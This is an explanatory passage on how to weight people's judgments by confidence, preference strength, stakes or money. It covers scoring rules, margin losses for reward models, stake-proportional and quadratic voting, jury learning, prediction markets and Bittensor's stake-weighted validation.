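When more confident votes count for more, people have a reason to exaggerate their confidence. In the opening example of the benefits office, draft B won the confidence-weighted vote by 9 points to 8. Tom, who preferred A and put his confidence at 2, could have made A win by writing 4. If everyone writes 10, the votes are equal again. Until then, people who admit their doubts lose influence to those who exaggerate.

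Exaggerating confidence can also change how sure people feel. In experiments by Andreassen, Frith and Yon, changing how much confidence people expressed to others also changed how sure they felt when alone. A project that rewards raters for sounding certain may gradually make them certain, which would make even their honest reports less useful.

Scoring rules such as the Brier score discourage raters from exaggerating their confidence, as long as the project eventually learns the right answer and the raters care more about their scores than about which answer wins. A volunteer who wants a favourite model to top a leaderboard may accept a bad score.

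Scoring rules do less to correct sincere overconfidence. Someone who is 95% confident but right only 55% of the time will score badly, but has no reason to report a different number until the feedback changes their mind. In the meantime, a project can use those scores to give the person's judgments less weight. Scoring rules also can't solve the Philadelphia problem, because the voters already report their beliefs honestly.

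For questions whose answers nobody can check, such as matters of taste, Prelec and colleagues recommend another method, the Bayesian truth serum. It rewards people for accurately predicting others' answers and for giving answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. Under the method's assumptions, people score best by answering honestly. The plain surprisingly popular rule lacks this incentive for honesty. As *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes, it assumes that people do not answer strategically, and someone who wants an option to win can predict few votes for it so that its real total looks surprising.

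### How sure, and how much better?

With preference labels, a project also has to separate how sure a rater is that one answer is better from how much better they think it is. If two recipes are identical except for a typo in one, nearly every rater will be sure that the clean one is better, but only slightly better. If one of two answers about a child's dose of paracetamol is dangerous, a rater may be only 60% sure which one it is and still think that the safe answer is vastly better.

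Plain choices mix up how sure raters are that one answer is better with how much the difference matters. Suppose 99% of raters prefer a clean recipe to one with a typo, but only 60% prefer a safe dose to an unsafe one. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the clean recipe a lead of 4.6 and the safe dose a lead of only 0.4. A reward model trained on those choices would give the typo about eleven times the weight of the dose.

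The two measures also justify different weights. A rater's certainty is a reason to give their label more weight if they are judging a fact, such as which dose is safe, but not if the project wants to know what people like, just as a voter who has no doubts still gets one vote. How much better one answer is than another matters when a model has to trade one quality against another, and a project can use this information in training even if every rater has an equal say.

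Some projects therefore ask raters whether an answer is slightly better, better or much better, and use the reply in training. Normally, the designers fit a reward model by minimising −ln σ(*d*), where *d* is the preferred answer's lead and σ(*d*) is the Bradley–Terry chance that it wins. For its Llama 2 models in 2023, Meta used a version that subtracts a margin *m*, which is larger for stronger preferences. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared it with a "scaled" version of their own:

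$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\ln \sigma(d - m) \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m \ln \sigma(d)$$

They set *m* to 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The table shows how strongly each label pushes the reward model to widen a lead that is already 2.

| Label | Standard | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Better | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Much better | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.36 |

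The scaled version uses strength as a weight, so one "much better" label counts as much as three "slightly better" labels. The margin version uses strength to set a target, *m*, for the preferred response's lead in score, and a label has a strong effect on training until that lead is well above *m*.

Wang and colleagues tested all three on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The standard and margin versions both scored 91.5, and the scaled version scored 92.7. When they started from a model that had already learned to predict helpfulness ratings, the standard, margin and scaled versions scored 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7. In both cases the scaled version scored about one point higher than the standard version, and the margin version scored the same or slightly higher.

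Strength labels may help so little because raters disagree about them. Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge most pairs, and their agreement on direction and strength was only 0.489, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers raised this to 0.878 by keeping the three most similar judgments on each pair and dropping pairs that were still too close or too disputed. But removing disagreement necessarily raises agreement, and it gives the outvoted raters no weight.

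### Newer ways to measure strength

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) rank each rater's own choices from strongest to weakest, which avoids comparing one person's "clearly better" with another's. They then train the reward model to leave a wider gap between the two answers' scores when the preference is stronger. They trained on judgments of paired answers from 227 crowdworkers, four per pair, and measured the results on a newer version of RewardBench.

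Using the raters' own reports of how strong their preferences were improved the score by 0.6 points, which could be chance. Using response time did not help, though people were expected to choose faster when they had a strong preference. The researchers suspect it failed because raters also had to write justifications, which took extra time. But ranking pairs by how much the four raters agreed raised the score by 3.0 points. With this ranking, the researchers could also match the standard method using about 30% fewer pairs.

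So the number of people who agreed was more useful than how strongly each claimed to feel. Most projects pay for only one label per pair, so they cannot measure agreement. Agreement also has the weakness that Koriat found in confidence, since four people who share a misconception will agree about it. And if everyone spots the typo but people disagree about the dose, ranking by agreement puts the typo higher.

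*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) replaces the numerical scale with another comparison. Raters see two preferences, each between two answers, and say which preference is stronger. The gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers in the weaker preference becomes the margin for the stronger one. Raters don't have to decide what "much better" means, but they have to read four answers to supply each label.

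The most direct attempt to separate strength from doubt is by Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. They begin with a Bradley–Terry formula that includes a noise level *q* for each prompt:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)/q}}$$

With *q* at 10, the safe dose can have a lead of 4 and still win only 60% of the time. With *q* at 0.1, the clean recipe needs a lead of just 0.46 to win 99% of the time. The larger lead makes the dose matter more than the typo, as it should. But *q* can't be determined from choices alone, because doubling both the lead and the noise leaves every probability the same. The researchers therefore use strength labels to set margins, and train a small network to estimate *q* from the prompt. Because most prompts have only one pair of answers, the network must learn from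 patterns across many prompts.

Khorasani and colleagues tested the method in direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot on preference labels without a separate reward model. The best version beat ordinary training in 68.0% of contests on one set of prompts and 65.3% on another. But a reward model judged those contests, and this version also corrects for the length of answers, so the win rates do not isolate the effect of strength and noise. They also caution that their estimate of *q* may reflect errors in their trial models as well as raters' doubts.

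A project can ask raters the same question twice instead of asking how sure they are. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people often answer without having a real preference, and that inconsistent answers can reveal this. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If inconsistency were only random noise, removing those raters should have moved the averages much less.

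Consistency is harder to fake than a high confidence rating, but it is an imperfect reason to give a rater's judgment more weight. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and one who always takes it to mean comforting will both be consistent, though they are answering different questions. A rater who wavers over a hard moral question may also have thought about it more than one who gives the same quick answer twice.

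## Should the people most affected count for more?

The people who have to use a chatbot may have far more to lose than a rater who never has to, even if the rater is more certain which chatbot is better.

Suppose the five residents of a block of flats vote on replacing the caretaker's phone line with a chatbot. Four would save a little time on repair requests, which is worth 1 to each. The fifth, Maud, is blind and can't use the chat window, so she would lose 10. With equal votes, the chatbot wins four to one, although Maud would lose 6 more than the others would gain in total. If each vote counts in proportion to what the voter stands to gain or lose, the phone line stays by 10 to 4.

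Brighouse and Fleurbaey proposed in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that power in every kind of decision should be proportional to people's stakes. They measure a person's stake by how much the decision affects how well that person's life goes, not by money. Feeling strongly about a decision does not by itself give someone a stake in it. Under this principle, equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as they think is the case in national elections.

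The usual argument for political equality is that equal votes show equal respect. Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer that letting people with little at stake overrule someone with a lot at stake is hardly respectful. They add that people have more control over their own lives if they have more power over the decisions that affect them most.

They also offer a short theorem. In its simplest form, let *g*<sub>i</sub> be what person *i* gains if the group chooses X over Y, with losses counted as negative. If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, and each person's weight is the size of their gain or loss, then

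$$\sum_{i \text{ votes X}} |g_i| \;-\; \sum_{i \text{ votes Y}} |g_i| \;=\; \sum_{\text{all } i} g_i$$

X therefore wins exactly when it brings more total benefit than Y. The rule also can't produce a cycle of majorities like the one in Conitzer and colleagues' example. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a vote can still be useful when the stakes are known, because we often know roughly how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option they prefer.

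The theorem needs a separate weight for each pair of options, which is easy to get wrong. Rosa had the deciding vote in the benefits office example because she would lose 600 pounds if her appeal failed. But if drafts A and C would both get her appeal in on time, she has no stake in the choice between them, and A beats C.

Weighting by stake does not always protect a minority either. If eleven neighbours each gained 1 from the chatbot, they would outvote Maud by 11 to 10. Some AI researchers build a different rule into training, one that protects the worst-off group whatever the totals are. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) suggests that rights not meant to be traded should limit the options before anyone votes. For example, the residents could agree that every option must include a phone line, and then vote on the rest.

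### Who counts as affected?

The proportionality principle builds on an older idea, the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces it to a maxim in the law code of the Roman emperor Justinian. The political philosopher Robert Goodin gave it its best-known modern form in 2007 and restated it in *Democratically Binding* (Goodin, 2011). In his version, people should get a vote if any possible decision on any possible agenda would probably affect them. The rule has to be this broad because who is affected depends on what the group decides, which depends on who votes. Goodin accepts that, ideally, nearly everyone in the world would therefore vote on nearly everything.

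This answers the question of which population Coyne's "mini-legislature" of raters should represent, though the answer is impractical. The pool should include users in every country and people who never use the product, such as job applicants whose letters an employer's AI sorts.

Goodin argues that including too many people does no harm, because people with no interest in the result will vote at random and cancel one another out. But random votes cancel out only on average. Suppose 100 affected people favour a change by 60 to 40, and 10,000 unaffected voters toss coins. The coin tosses typically produce a margin of about 100 votes, much larger than the affected group's margin of 20, so the side that most affected people prefer wins only about 58% of the time. Goodin also admits that there is a problem if unaffected people do not vote at random. Raters who can hear, for example, are unlikely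 to vote at random on whether a joke about deaf people is acceptable.

Knowing who is affected does not settle how much each of them should count. In a chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray, 2024), Goodin points out that some laws affect some citizens far more than others, yet we still think each citizen should have one vote on every law. Bengtson and Nielsen (2025), in *Having enough of a say*, defend equal votes on the ground that everyone should have enough of a say. How much say one vote gives depends on how many votes other people have, so giving some people extra votes can leave the others with too little. In an example from Brighouse and Fleurbaey, one voter has a single vote and three others have two votes each. Any two of the three form a majority, so the single vote can never change the result. A project that gives affected raters extra weight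 should check that the other raters can still change the result.

### Who measures the stakes?

Someone has to put numbers on the stakes, and Maud has an obvious reason to exaggerate hers. *The Axiom of Consent* warns that people can report their stakes strategically, that some stakes are uncertain or impossible to compare, and that a sum of money can leave out dignity, rights or irreversible harm. It recommends stating which effects the weights leave out and checking whether another plausible scale would change the result. In the block of flats, any figure above 4 for Maud gives the same result, so the residents don't need to settle whether she would lose 7 or 20.

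Rough estimates of people's stakes can be very useful, because seeing the problem with a majority vote doesn't require exact figures. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, give the example of a city voting on taller buildings with affordable flats. Ten per cent of residents are renters who might lose their homes, and each would gain 100 units of benefit from the proposal. The other 90% are homeowners who would each lose 1. The proposal fails under majority rule, even though the renters' total gain would be more than ten times the homeowners' total loss.

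Flanigan and colleagues measure such failures by distortion:

$$\text{distortion} = \text{the largest possible value of } \frac{\text{total benefit of the best option}}{\text{total benefit of the winning option}}$$

If a rule that always names one winner uses only people's rankings, distortion has no upper limit, because a ranking doesn't show whether a voter cares a little or a lot. If the rule weights votes by exact stakes and picks the option with the most weighted first-place votes, distortion can't exceed the number of options. Inaccurate stakes multiply that limit by δ, a measure of their inaccuracy. With three options and a δ of 10, the limit rises from 3 to 30, which is poor but better than no limit. Most other rules that always name one winner, however, improve little when the stakes are known.

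A different model gives a more encouraging result for two options. *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice* (2019) treats voters and options as points in space, and a voter is worse off the further away the winner is. In the worst case, majority rule leaves voters three times as badly off as the best option would. Knowing whether the strength of each voter's preference passes each of two well-chosen thresholds reduces that to 1.67 times. Knowing the exact strengths reduces it to 1.41, so the two thresholds provide most of the benefit.

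Sometimes people who care more get more influence without anyone measuring how much they care, because those who care less don't take part. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that if a 40% minority cares a great deal and a 60% majority hardly cares, the minority wins an equal vote once enough of the majority stays home. More than a third of the majority would have to stay home. A company that relies on voluntary feedback may get a similar effect, but only if the people it harms can take part. Maud, who can't use the chat window, could not use a feedback button inside it.

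### Biased judges and rich ones

People with a lot at stake may judge badly. A man whose father died after following a chatbot's medical advice may overestimate how often such advice is dangerous. That is a good reason not to give his estimate extra weight, but he still has as much right to a say in how much risk is acceptable, because nobody expects voters to be neutral. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would likewise let experts persuade others when people's interests differ, but would not give the experts extra votes.

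Tanasoca (2025), in *Proportionality in its place*, considers keeping votes equal but having people first explain how a decision affects them, then vote after giving each person's claim the weight it deserves. Maud would keep the phone line only if two of her four neighbours changed their minds. This approach needs no official measure of stakes and lets other people judge a biased claim, but it depends on their goodwill.

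The objection about wealth is harder to answer. Suppose a landlord with 10 million pounds would gain 50,000 from software that screens tenants, while a tenant with savings of 2,000 would lose 1,000. If stakes are measured in pounds, the landlord counts for 50 times as much as the tenant. Brighouse and Fleurbaey avoid this by using a function *f* that gives more weight to the gains and losses of people who are badly off:

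$$w_i = |f(I_i(X)) - f(I_i(Y))|$$

Here *I*<sub>i</sub>(X) is how well off person *i* would be under option X. If we use wealth as a crude measure of that and take *f* to be the natural logarithm, the landlord's weight is 0.005 and the tenant's is 0.69, about 140 times as large.

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, also want votes to be proportional to how much a decision affects people, but they reject this adjustment. People disagree about how much priority the badly off should have, and the adjustment settles that question before anybody has voted. In an AI project, the company would probably settle it. Angell and Huseby also claim that the method gives two equally well-off people equal stakes even when the decision hardly affects one of them. This is wrong because the formula gives barely any weight to someone whose life barely changes.

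Their own answer to the wealth objection is that a large sum of money is not the same as a strong interest. A small group's loss of a place that matters to its traditional way of life may outweigh a billionaire's loss on one investment. They add that control over one's life matters more to people who have little of it, which indirectly gives the badly off some priority. They concede that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people.

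### Quadratic voting

A group can avoid measuring stakes by giving everyone the same total voting power and letting them divide it among many decisions. Goodin and Ana Tanasoca proposed this in 2014, and Flanigan and colleagues analyse a scheme of the same kind. People show how much a decision matters to them by how much voting power they give up on other decisions.

If every vote costs the same, though, a self-interested person does best by putting everything on the one issue where a vote is worth most to them, even if they care almost as much about the next. Quadratic voting, which the law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl developed, corrects this by making each further vote on an issue cost more than the last. The total cost of *n* votes, and the cost of the *n*th vote alone, are

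$$C(n) = n^2 \qquad C(n) - C(n-1) = 2n - 1$$

The first vote costs 1 credit, the second 3 and the third 5, so three votes cost 9 credits and ten cost 100.

Suppose each resident gets 100 credits for the year's decisions. In the vote on the chatbot, Maud's four neighbours each spend 1 credit and cast one vote. If Maud spends all 100, she casts ten votes and wins 10 to 4, the same result as weighting by stakes. If she guesses that her neighbours will spend little, she can buy five votes for 25 credits and keep 75 for the vote on the broken lift.

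The square in the formula makes votes proportional to stakes. Suppose winning is worth *g* to a voter, each extra vote raises the chance of winning by *p*, and a credit is worth λ to the voter for use on other decisions. The voter then chooses the *n* that maximises

$$p\,g\,n - \lambda n^2, \quad \text{which gives} \quad n = \frac{p\,g}{2\lambda}$$

Someone with ten times the stake buys ten times the votes, provided that *p* and λ are the same for everyone.

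Budgets therefore have to be equal. A resident with 10,000 credits could buy 100 votes on a single issue, while the others could buy at most ten. If people paid in money, a rich resident would hardly notice the cost and would buy more votes than a poorer resident with the same stake.

Equal budgets still treat people unequally if some have more at stake overall. Maud needs credits for the lift, the door buzzer and the fire alarm, while a neighbour who cares only about parking can spend all 100 on that. In the scheme that Flanigan and colleagues analyse, the limit on distortion rises as people's total stakes become more unequal. Angell and Huseby reject equal totals in principle because they think a person's say in one decision should not depend on their say in others. They admit that equal totals would be easier to administer and might intrude less on people's privacy.

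Quadratic voting also needs verified identities, because without them people could gain extra votes by creating fake accounts. Someone with 100 credits can buy ten votes from one account, but could buy 100 votes by spreading those credits over 100 accounts, since the first vote from each account costs only one credit.

Even if people vote honestly, their votes show how much they care about a decision, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey distinguish from how much it affects them. A neighbour who simply hates chatbots could cast as many votes as Maud.

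A group that already knows its members' stakes can use a similar curve to shrink the largest ones. *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (2025) studies ways to convert stakes into voting weights that keep voters in the same order but limit each voter's share of the total. If the benefits office took the square root of each rater's stake, Rosa's share would fall from 67% to 45%. Draft C would still come first, but the other raters could now outvote her if they agreed on a draft.

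### Letting the developer fill the jury

A developer who can't measure individual stakes can use membership of a group as a stand-in. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system for detecting toxic comments that works this way:

1. The researchers train a model on many people's labels to predict how each of those people would judge a comment they have not seen.
2. The developer decides who sits on the jury. A jury of twelve might have six women and six men, split evenly between four ethnic groups.
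3. The system draws raters at random to fill the seats and predicts each one's verdict. It repeats the draw many times.
4. The system averages the verdicts within each jury and takes the median of those averages as the result.

The seats act as weights. If a group makes up 2% of the raters but gets three of the twelve seats, each member has on average 12.5 times the influence they would have under equal weights.

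Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. Their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people as a large existing dataset. Using these juries changed 14% of the system's classifications. The system also predicted individual jurors' views better than a standard model trained on combined labels, with an average error of 0.62 compared with 1.05.

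The 14% shows that the choice of weights makes a real difference. It can't show that the new decisions were better, because people disagree about what counts as toxic and there is no agreed correct answer to check against. The system makes the choice of weights visible, and can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse a decision. But the moderators chose the juries, and a company could choose whichever groups gave the answers it wanted. The jurors also never saw the comments that the system judged on their behalf.

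The developer can also change the jury to suit the comment, for example by giving religious groups more seats when a comment is about religion. In 2023 Eve Fleisig, Rediet Abebe and Dan Klein took this further with a model that works out which group a piece of text may target and predicts how members of that group would rate it. A joke about wheelchair users is then judged by how wheelchair users would rate it, even if they are a tiny share of the raters. This comes closer to the proportionality principle, because the people with the most at stake change from one text to the next. But someone whose harmless post a moderator deletes also has a stake, and members of the targeted group may disagree with each other.

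### Authors judging their own videos

Arena uses a simpler rule for its video rankings, which are based on real votes instead of predicted ones. Since March 2026, only the person who wrote a prompt can vote on the resulting videos. Visitors used to request videos on the chat service Discord, where other members could see the results and vote on them. Arena limited voting after it moved the contests to its own website, and it dropped its separate "Author Vote" category because every new vote now came from an author.

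Arena presents the rule as a consequence of the move and does not justify it by who is most affected. The rule still gives the vote to the person who requested the video, who probably has the most use for it. That person also knows best what the prompt meant, so their vote is good evidence of whether the model did what they wanted. A stranger might prefer a prettier video of a dog when the requester had asked for a cat.

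The rule does not give people influence on the ranking in proportion to their stakes. A hobbyist who makes videos every day has far more influence than someone who needs one video for a funeral. The person who requests a video also may not be the one most affected by it. If a man asks for a video that mocks his former wife, he can vote on which model did it better, but she cannot.

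## Does money behind a judgment earn it more weight?

People who bet on a forecast choose their stake and lose it if they are wrong, unlike Maud, who did not choose to have a stake in the caretaker's phone line. Weights based on bets can therefore correct themselves, because money moves from people who forecast badly to people who forecast well, along with the influence it carries.

The usual way to put money behind a judgment is a prediction market, where people trade contracts on future events. A contract might pay £1 if a company releases its next AI model by June, and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 44p, people read the price as a 44% chance of release by then. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up, and anyone who thinks it is lower can sell.

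### How a price combines beliefs

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, worked out what the price means if every trader maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth. For such a trader, going from 100 to 200 pounds is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. If trader *i* has wealth *w*<sub>i</sub> and believes the probability is *p*<sub>i</sub>, the price settles at

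$$p_m = \frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This is a mean weighted by wealth. Suppose Greta has 100 pounds and believes the release has an 80% chance, while Hugo has 900 pounds and puts it at 40%. The price is 44%, whereas an equally weighted average would be 60%. At 44p, Greta spends 64 pounds on contracts that pay if the release happens, and Hugo spends 82 pounds on contracts that pay if it doesn't. Each buys 146 contracts, so the market balances.

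Once the outcome is known, each trader's wealth becomes

$$w_i \times \frac{p_i}{p_m} \text{ if the event happens, and } w_i \times \frac{1-p_i}{1-p_m} \text{ if it does not}$$

If the company releases the model, Greta ends up with about 182 pounds and Hugo with 818. She has 36 and he has 964 if it doesn't. If the release happens and each of them gives the next question the same probability they gave this one, the price will be 47%, because Greta will have a larger share of the money.

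Wealth won in this way is a track record. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that each trader's wealth changes exactly as Bayes' law, the standard rule for learning from evidence, would change the probability that this trader is the one to believe. If the true chance is 80% every time, Greta needs about seven questions on average to catch up with Hugo. She would need about 21 if she started with 1 pound against his 999. If the true chance were 50%, and Greta said so while Hugo still said 40%, she would need more than 100 questions, even starting with her 100 pounds.

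The market also guarantees a limit on how much worse its forecasts can be than the best trader's. A forecast's score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so lower is better. However many questions there are, the market's total score exceeds the best trader's by at most ln(1/*w*), where *w* is that trader's starting share of the money. For Greta, who started with a tenth, the limit is 2.3, which is the score for a single forecast that gives 10% to something that then happens.

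But the formula treats all money alike. Hugo deserves nine times Greta's influence if he won his 900 pounds by forecasting AI releases, but not if he got it by selling a flat. If he loses the money through bad forecasts, he can buy his influence back by topping up his account from his salary. A good forecaster who withdraws her winnings to pay the rent loses influence. A site that uses play money can avoid most of this by giving everyone the same starting sum and allowing no top-ups.

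The formula also depends on how traders treat risk, so a price reflects their confidence as well as their wealth. If Greta and Hugo were both willing to bet everything at any favourable odds, the price would be 40% and Greta would have no influence, because Hugo has enough money to keep trading until the price matches his belief. Cautious traders bet less than the logarithmic rule recommends, and Beygelzimer and colleagues show that their weight shrinks in proportion. If Hugo bets a third as much as the rule recommends and Greta bets in full, he counts as if he had 300 pounds, and the price is 50%.

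### Posting a stake beside a forecast

A market price doesn't reveal what each trader believes. Greta can't afford to push it to 80%, and someone who agrees with the price has no reason to trade. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, proposed a method that asks for beliefs directly. Everyone states a probability and puts a stake in a common pot, and the organiser later divides the pot by comparing their scores. A person's score *s* is 1 minus their Brier score. If person *i* staked *m*<sub>i</sub>, they get back

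$$m_i\left(1 + s_i - \frac{\sum_j m_j s_j}{\sum_j m_j}\right)$$

People who score above the stake-weighted average profit from those who score below it, so the organiser needs no money. If Greta stakes 100 pounds on 80% and Hugo stakes 900 on 40%, Greta gets back about 129 pounds if the event happens and 57 if it doesn't. Because they disagree about the odds, each can expect to gain about 14 pounds by their own estimate.

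Lambert and colleagues prove that people do best by stating what they believe, provided they care only about their expected winnings and don't change their minds when they learn what others think. They gain nothing by splitting a stake between several accounts. But nobody can more than double their money, so someone who correctly forecasts an event that everyone else thought nearly impossible wins far less than they would in an ordinary market.

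The method can also reward people who know nothing about the question. Chen, Devanur and colleagues point out in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* that when people disagree, someone can guarantee a profit by making a forecast between theirs. A stranger who sees Greta's and Hugo's forecasts and stakes 100 pounds on 44% gains 1.31 pounds whatever happens. That may be fair pay for averaging two forecasts, but it means that winnings don't always identify the best-informed person.

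A project that uses the stakes as weights meets another problem. As Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, explain, people who expect to beat the average should stake as much as they can, and everyone else should stake nothing. A stake therefore can't distinguish a slight advantage from a large one. Luo and colleagues change the payment to

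$$m_i\,(s_i - b_i - c\,m_i)$$

where *b*<sub>i</sub> is a benchmark based only on the other participants and *c* makes large stakes increasingly expensive. The best stake is then the person's expected lead over the benchmark divided by 2*c*. With *c* at 0.5, someone who expects to lead by 0.1 should stake 0.1, and someone who expects to lead by 0.3 should stake 0.3. In return, the organiser may have to cover a limited loss.

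The bettors in Luo and colleagues' experiments were four small language models, some of them trained on medical texts. Each learned from its winnings when to stake more. Weighting their answers by stake was about as accurate as methods that give a central system access to every model's internals. But the researchers note that an overconfident model may stake too much, as an overconfident person would.

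### Markets against polls

The main experiment comparing markets with polls was part of the Good Judgment Project. Atanasov, Mellers and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a market or to state probabilities in a poll, alone or in teams. The forecasts covered 261 geopolitical events over two seasons. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the teams had up to 15 members, and the researchers left out the superforecasters.

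In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. The team polls beat the market, most clearly in the early days of long-running questions, when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then corrected the average for under- or overconfidence. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov puts the reduction in errors at 10% to 20% and adds that about 20 questions per person gave a record worth using. Twenty or so questions are enough to improve an average over hundreds of people, but not to separate two forecasters as close as Priya and Joel.

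Part of the polls' success may have come from teamwork, since the traders had no teams. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, removed that difference by collecting both kinds of judgment from the same people. They asked 535 traders, across 113 questions, to state their own probability estimate each time they placed an order. The table gives the Brier scores, halved from the published figures to fit a scale from 0 to 1.

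| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.142 |
| The most recent fifth of beliefs only | 0.125 |
| The same, weighted by past accuracy | 0.109 |
| The same, extremized | 0.105 |
| Market price | 0.114 |
| Average of the price and the extremized beliefs | 0.105 |

The market price was more accurate than the average of people's stated beliefs until Dana and colleagues weighted people by their track records. Under their weighting, the best forecaster could count for 10,000 times as much as the worst. This suggests that much of a market's advantage over a plain average comes from giving skilled people more influence, which a project can do without betting. The fully adjusted beliefs were more accurate than the price, but the difference could be chance. Averaging the two was reliably more accurate than using the price alone, and came closer to the truth on 85%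 of the questions.

None of these traders risked their own money. In the second experiment, those who took part in at least 25 questions received a $250 gift card however well they traded, and they competed for a place on a leaderboard. Dana and colleagues cite earlier research in which play-money markets matched real-money ones. If that holds generally, the influence that successful traders gain matters most, whether or not anyone loses money.

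Results from real betting don't show a large advantage for cash either. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) found that the Las Vegas market for professional football was only 1% more accurate than a poll of football enthusiasts and 3% more accurate than a simple statistical model. The comparison with the poll may understate the market's advantage, because fans see the betting odds before they answer.

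People may also be poor at deciding how much to bet. Atanasov reports that forecasters who considered themselves experts on a topic were not reliably more accurate than more modest ones, and that traders often misjudge when to bet a lot or a little. A large bet is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge than large winnings from many earlier questions.

### Adding an AI forecaster to the price

If a market price already contained everything anyone knew, a forecaster with no money at stake could not improve it. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AIA Forecaster* with an AI system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several AI agents search the news and make separate forecasts, another agent looks into their disagreements, and the system then moves the resulting probability closer to 0% or 100%.

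The researchers made forecasts at five dates for each of 322 heavily traded questions on politics, economics and technology, 1,610 forecasts in all. The AI had a Brier score of 0.126 and the market price 0.111 (lower is better). A weighted average of the two, with about two thirds of the weight on the price and one third on the AI, scored 0.106. The less accurate forecaster still deserved substantial weight because some of its errors differed from the market's.

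The result was different on 76 easier questions, where the AI alone scored 0.075, the price scored 0.097, and the two combined scored 0.079, slightly worse than the AI alone. The right weight for a price therefore depends on the market and on what other forecasts are available. These weights were based on how well each forecast fitted the outcomes, and the AI received its share without betting anything. AI forecasters have improved since 2025 and might now receive a larger share, unless traders already use them, in which case the price includes much of the information in their forecasts.

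### Tokens as weights

Some projects go further and use money to weight judgments of AI outputs. The largest when Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, studied it was Bittensor, a network that pays people in its own digital token for running AI models and for judging them. It consists of separate markets called subnets, each for one kind of task. The people who run models are called miners, and those who score them are called validators. Payment works as follows:

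1. Validators test the miners' models and score the results.
2. For each miner, the software finds the stake-weighted median, the middle score when each validator counts in proportion to the tokens behind them.
3. It trims scores that stand out from this median and pays miners in proportion to the combined result.
4. It pays validators more the closer their scores are to the median.

A validator with 60% of the stake sets the median alone. If that validator gives a model 0.2 and all the others give it 0.9, the median is 0.2.

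Lui and Sun analysed daily records of 121,567 wallets in 64 subnets, from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. Many of the other wallets belonged to miners, who don't need a large stake, but even among validators alone, the richest 1% held 66%. These figures may not show how concentrated ownership is among people, because one person can own several wallets and many small holders can put their tokens behind one validator.

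Rewards also followed stake more closely than performance. For miners, the correlation between reward and stake was 0.5 to 0.8 in most subnets, while the correlation between reward and performance was 0.1 to 0.3. For validators, reward had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.95 with stake and about 0.5 with performance. A validator's "performance" only measures agreement with the median, so it could be high even if the median was wrong.

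A Bittensor validator loses income by disagreeing with the people who hold the most tokens, even if the validator is right. This is the main difference from a prediction market, where Hugo loses money if he is wrong about the release, whatever everybody else thinks. People can also buy Bittensor tokens, so someone can hold a large stake without any record of good judgment.

These figures need some caution because Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, a company in the same field, though they used public blockchain data. Their data also end the day before an upgrade changed how the network values its subnets, and stake may be less concentrated now. They propose capping each wallet's counted stake at the 88th percentile, which would make it harder for a few holders to form a majority.

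### Money, time and missing answers

Unequal wealth distorts a market most when the market has had little time to correct it. A pension fund that starts betting on AI can outweigh a thousand researchers on its first day. Even a large loss may not deter someone who gains more from being believed. A chief executive who is raising a billion pounds could bet £100,000 on rapid progress and treat the bet as advertising. A translator who fears losing her job to AI might bet on rapid progress as insurance, even if she thinks it unlikely.

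Markets also need enough traders. A question about whether one company's model will pass a safety test might attract five people, and the last price may be weeks old. Buyers in such a market often offer much less than sellers ask, and Dana and colleagues found that a wide gap made prices less accurate relative to stated beliefs. In laboratory experiments, Healy and colleagues (2010) found that a poll repeated over several rounds did better than a market when information was complex and traders were few.

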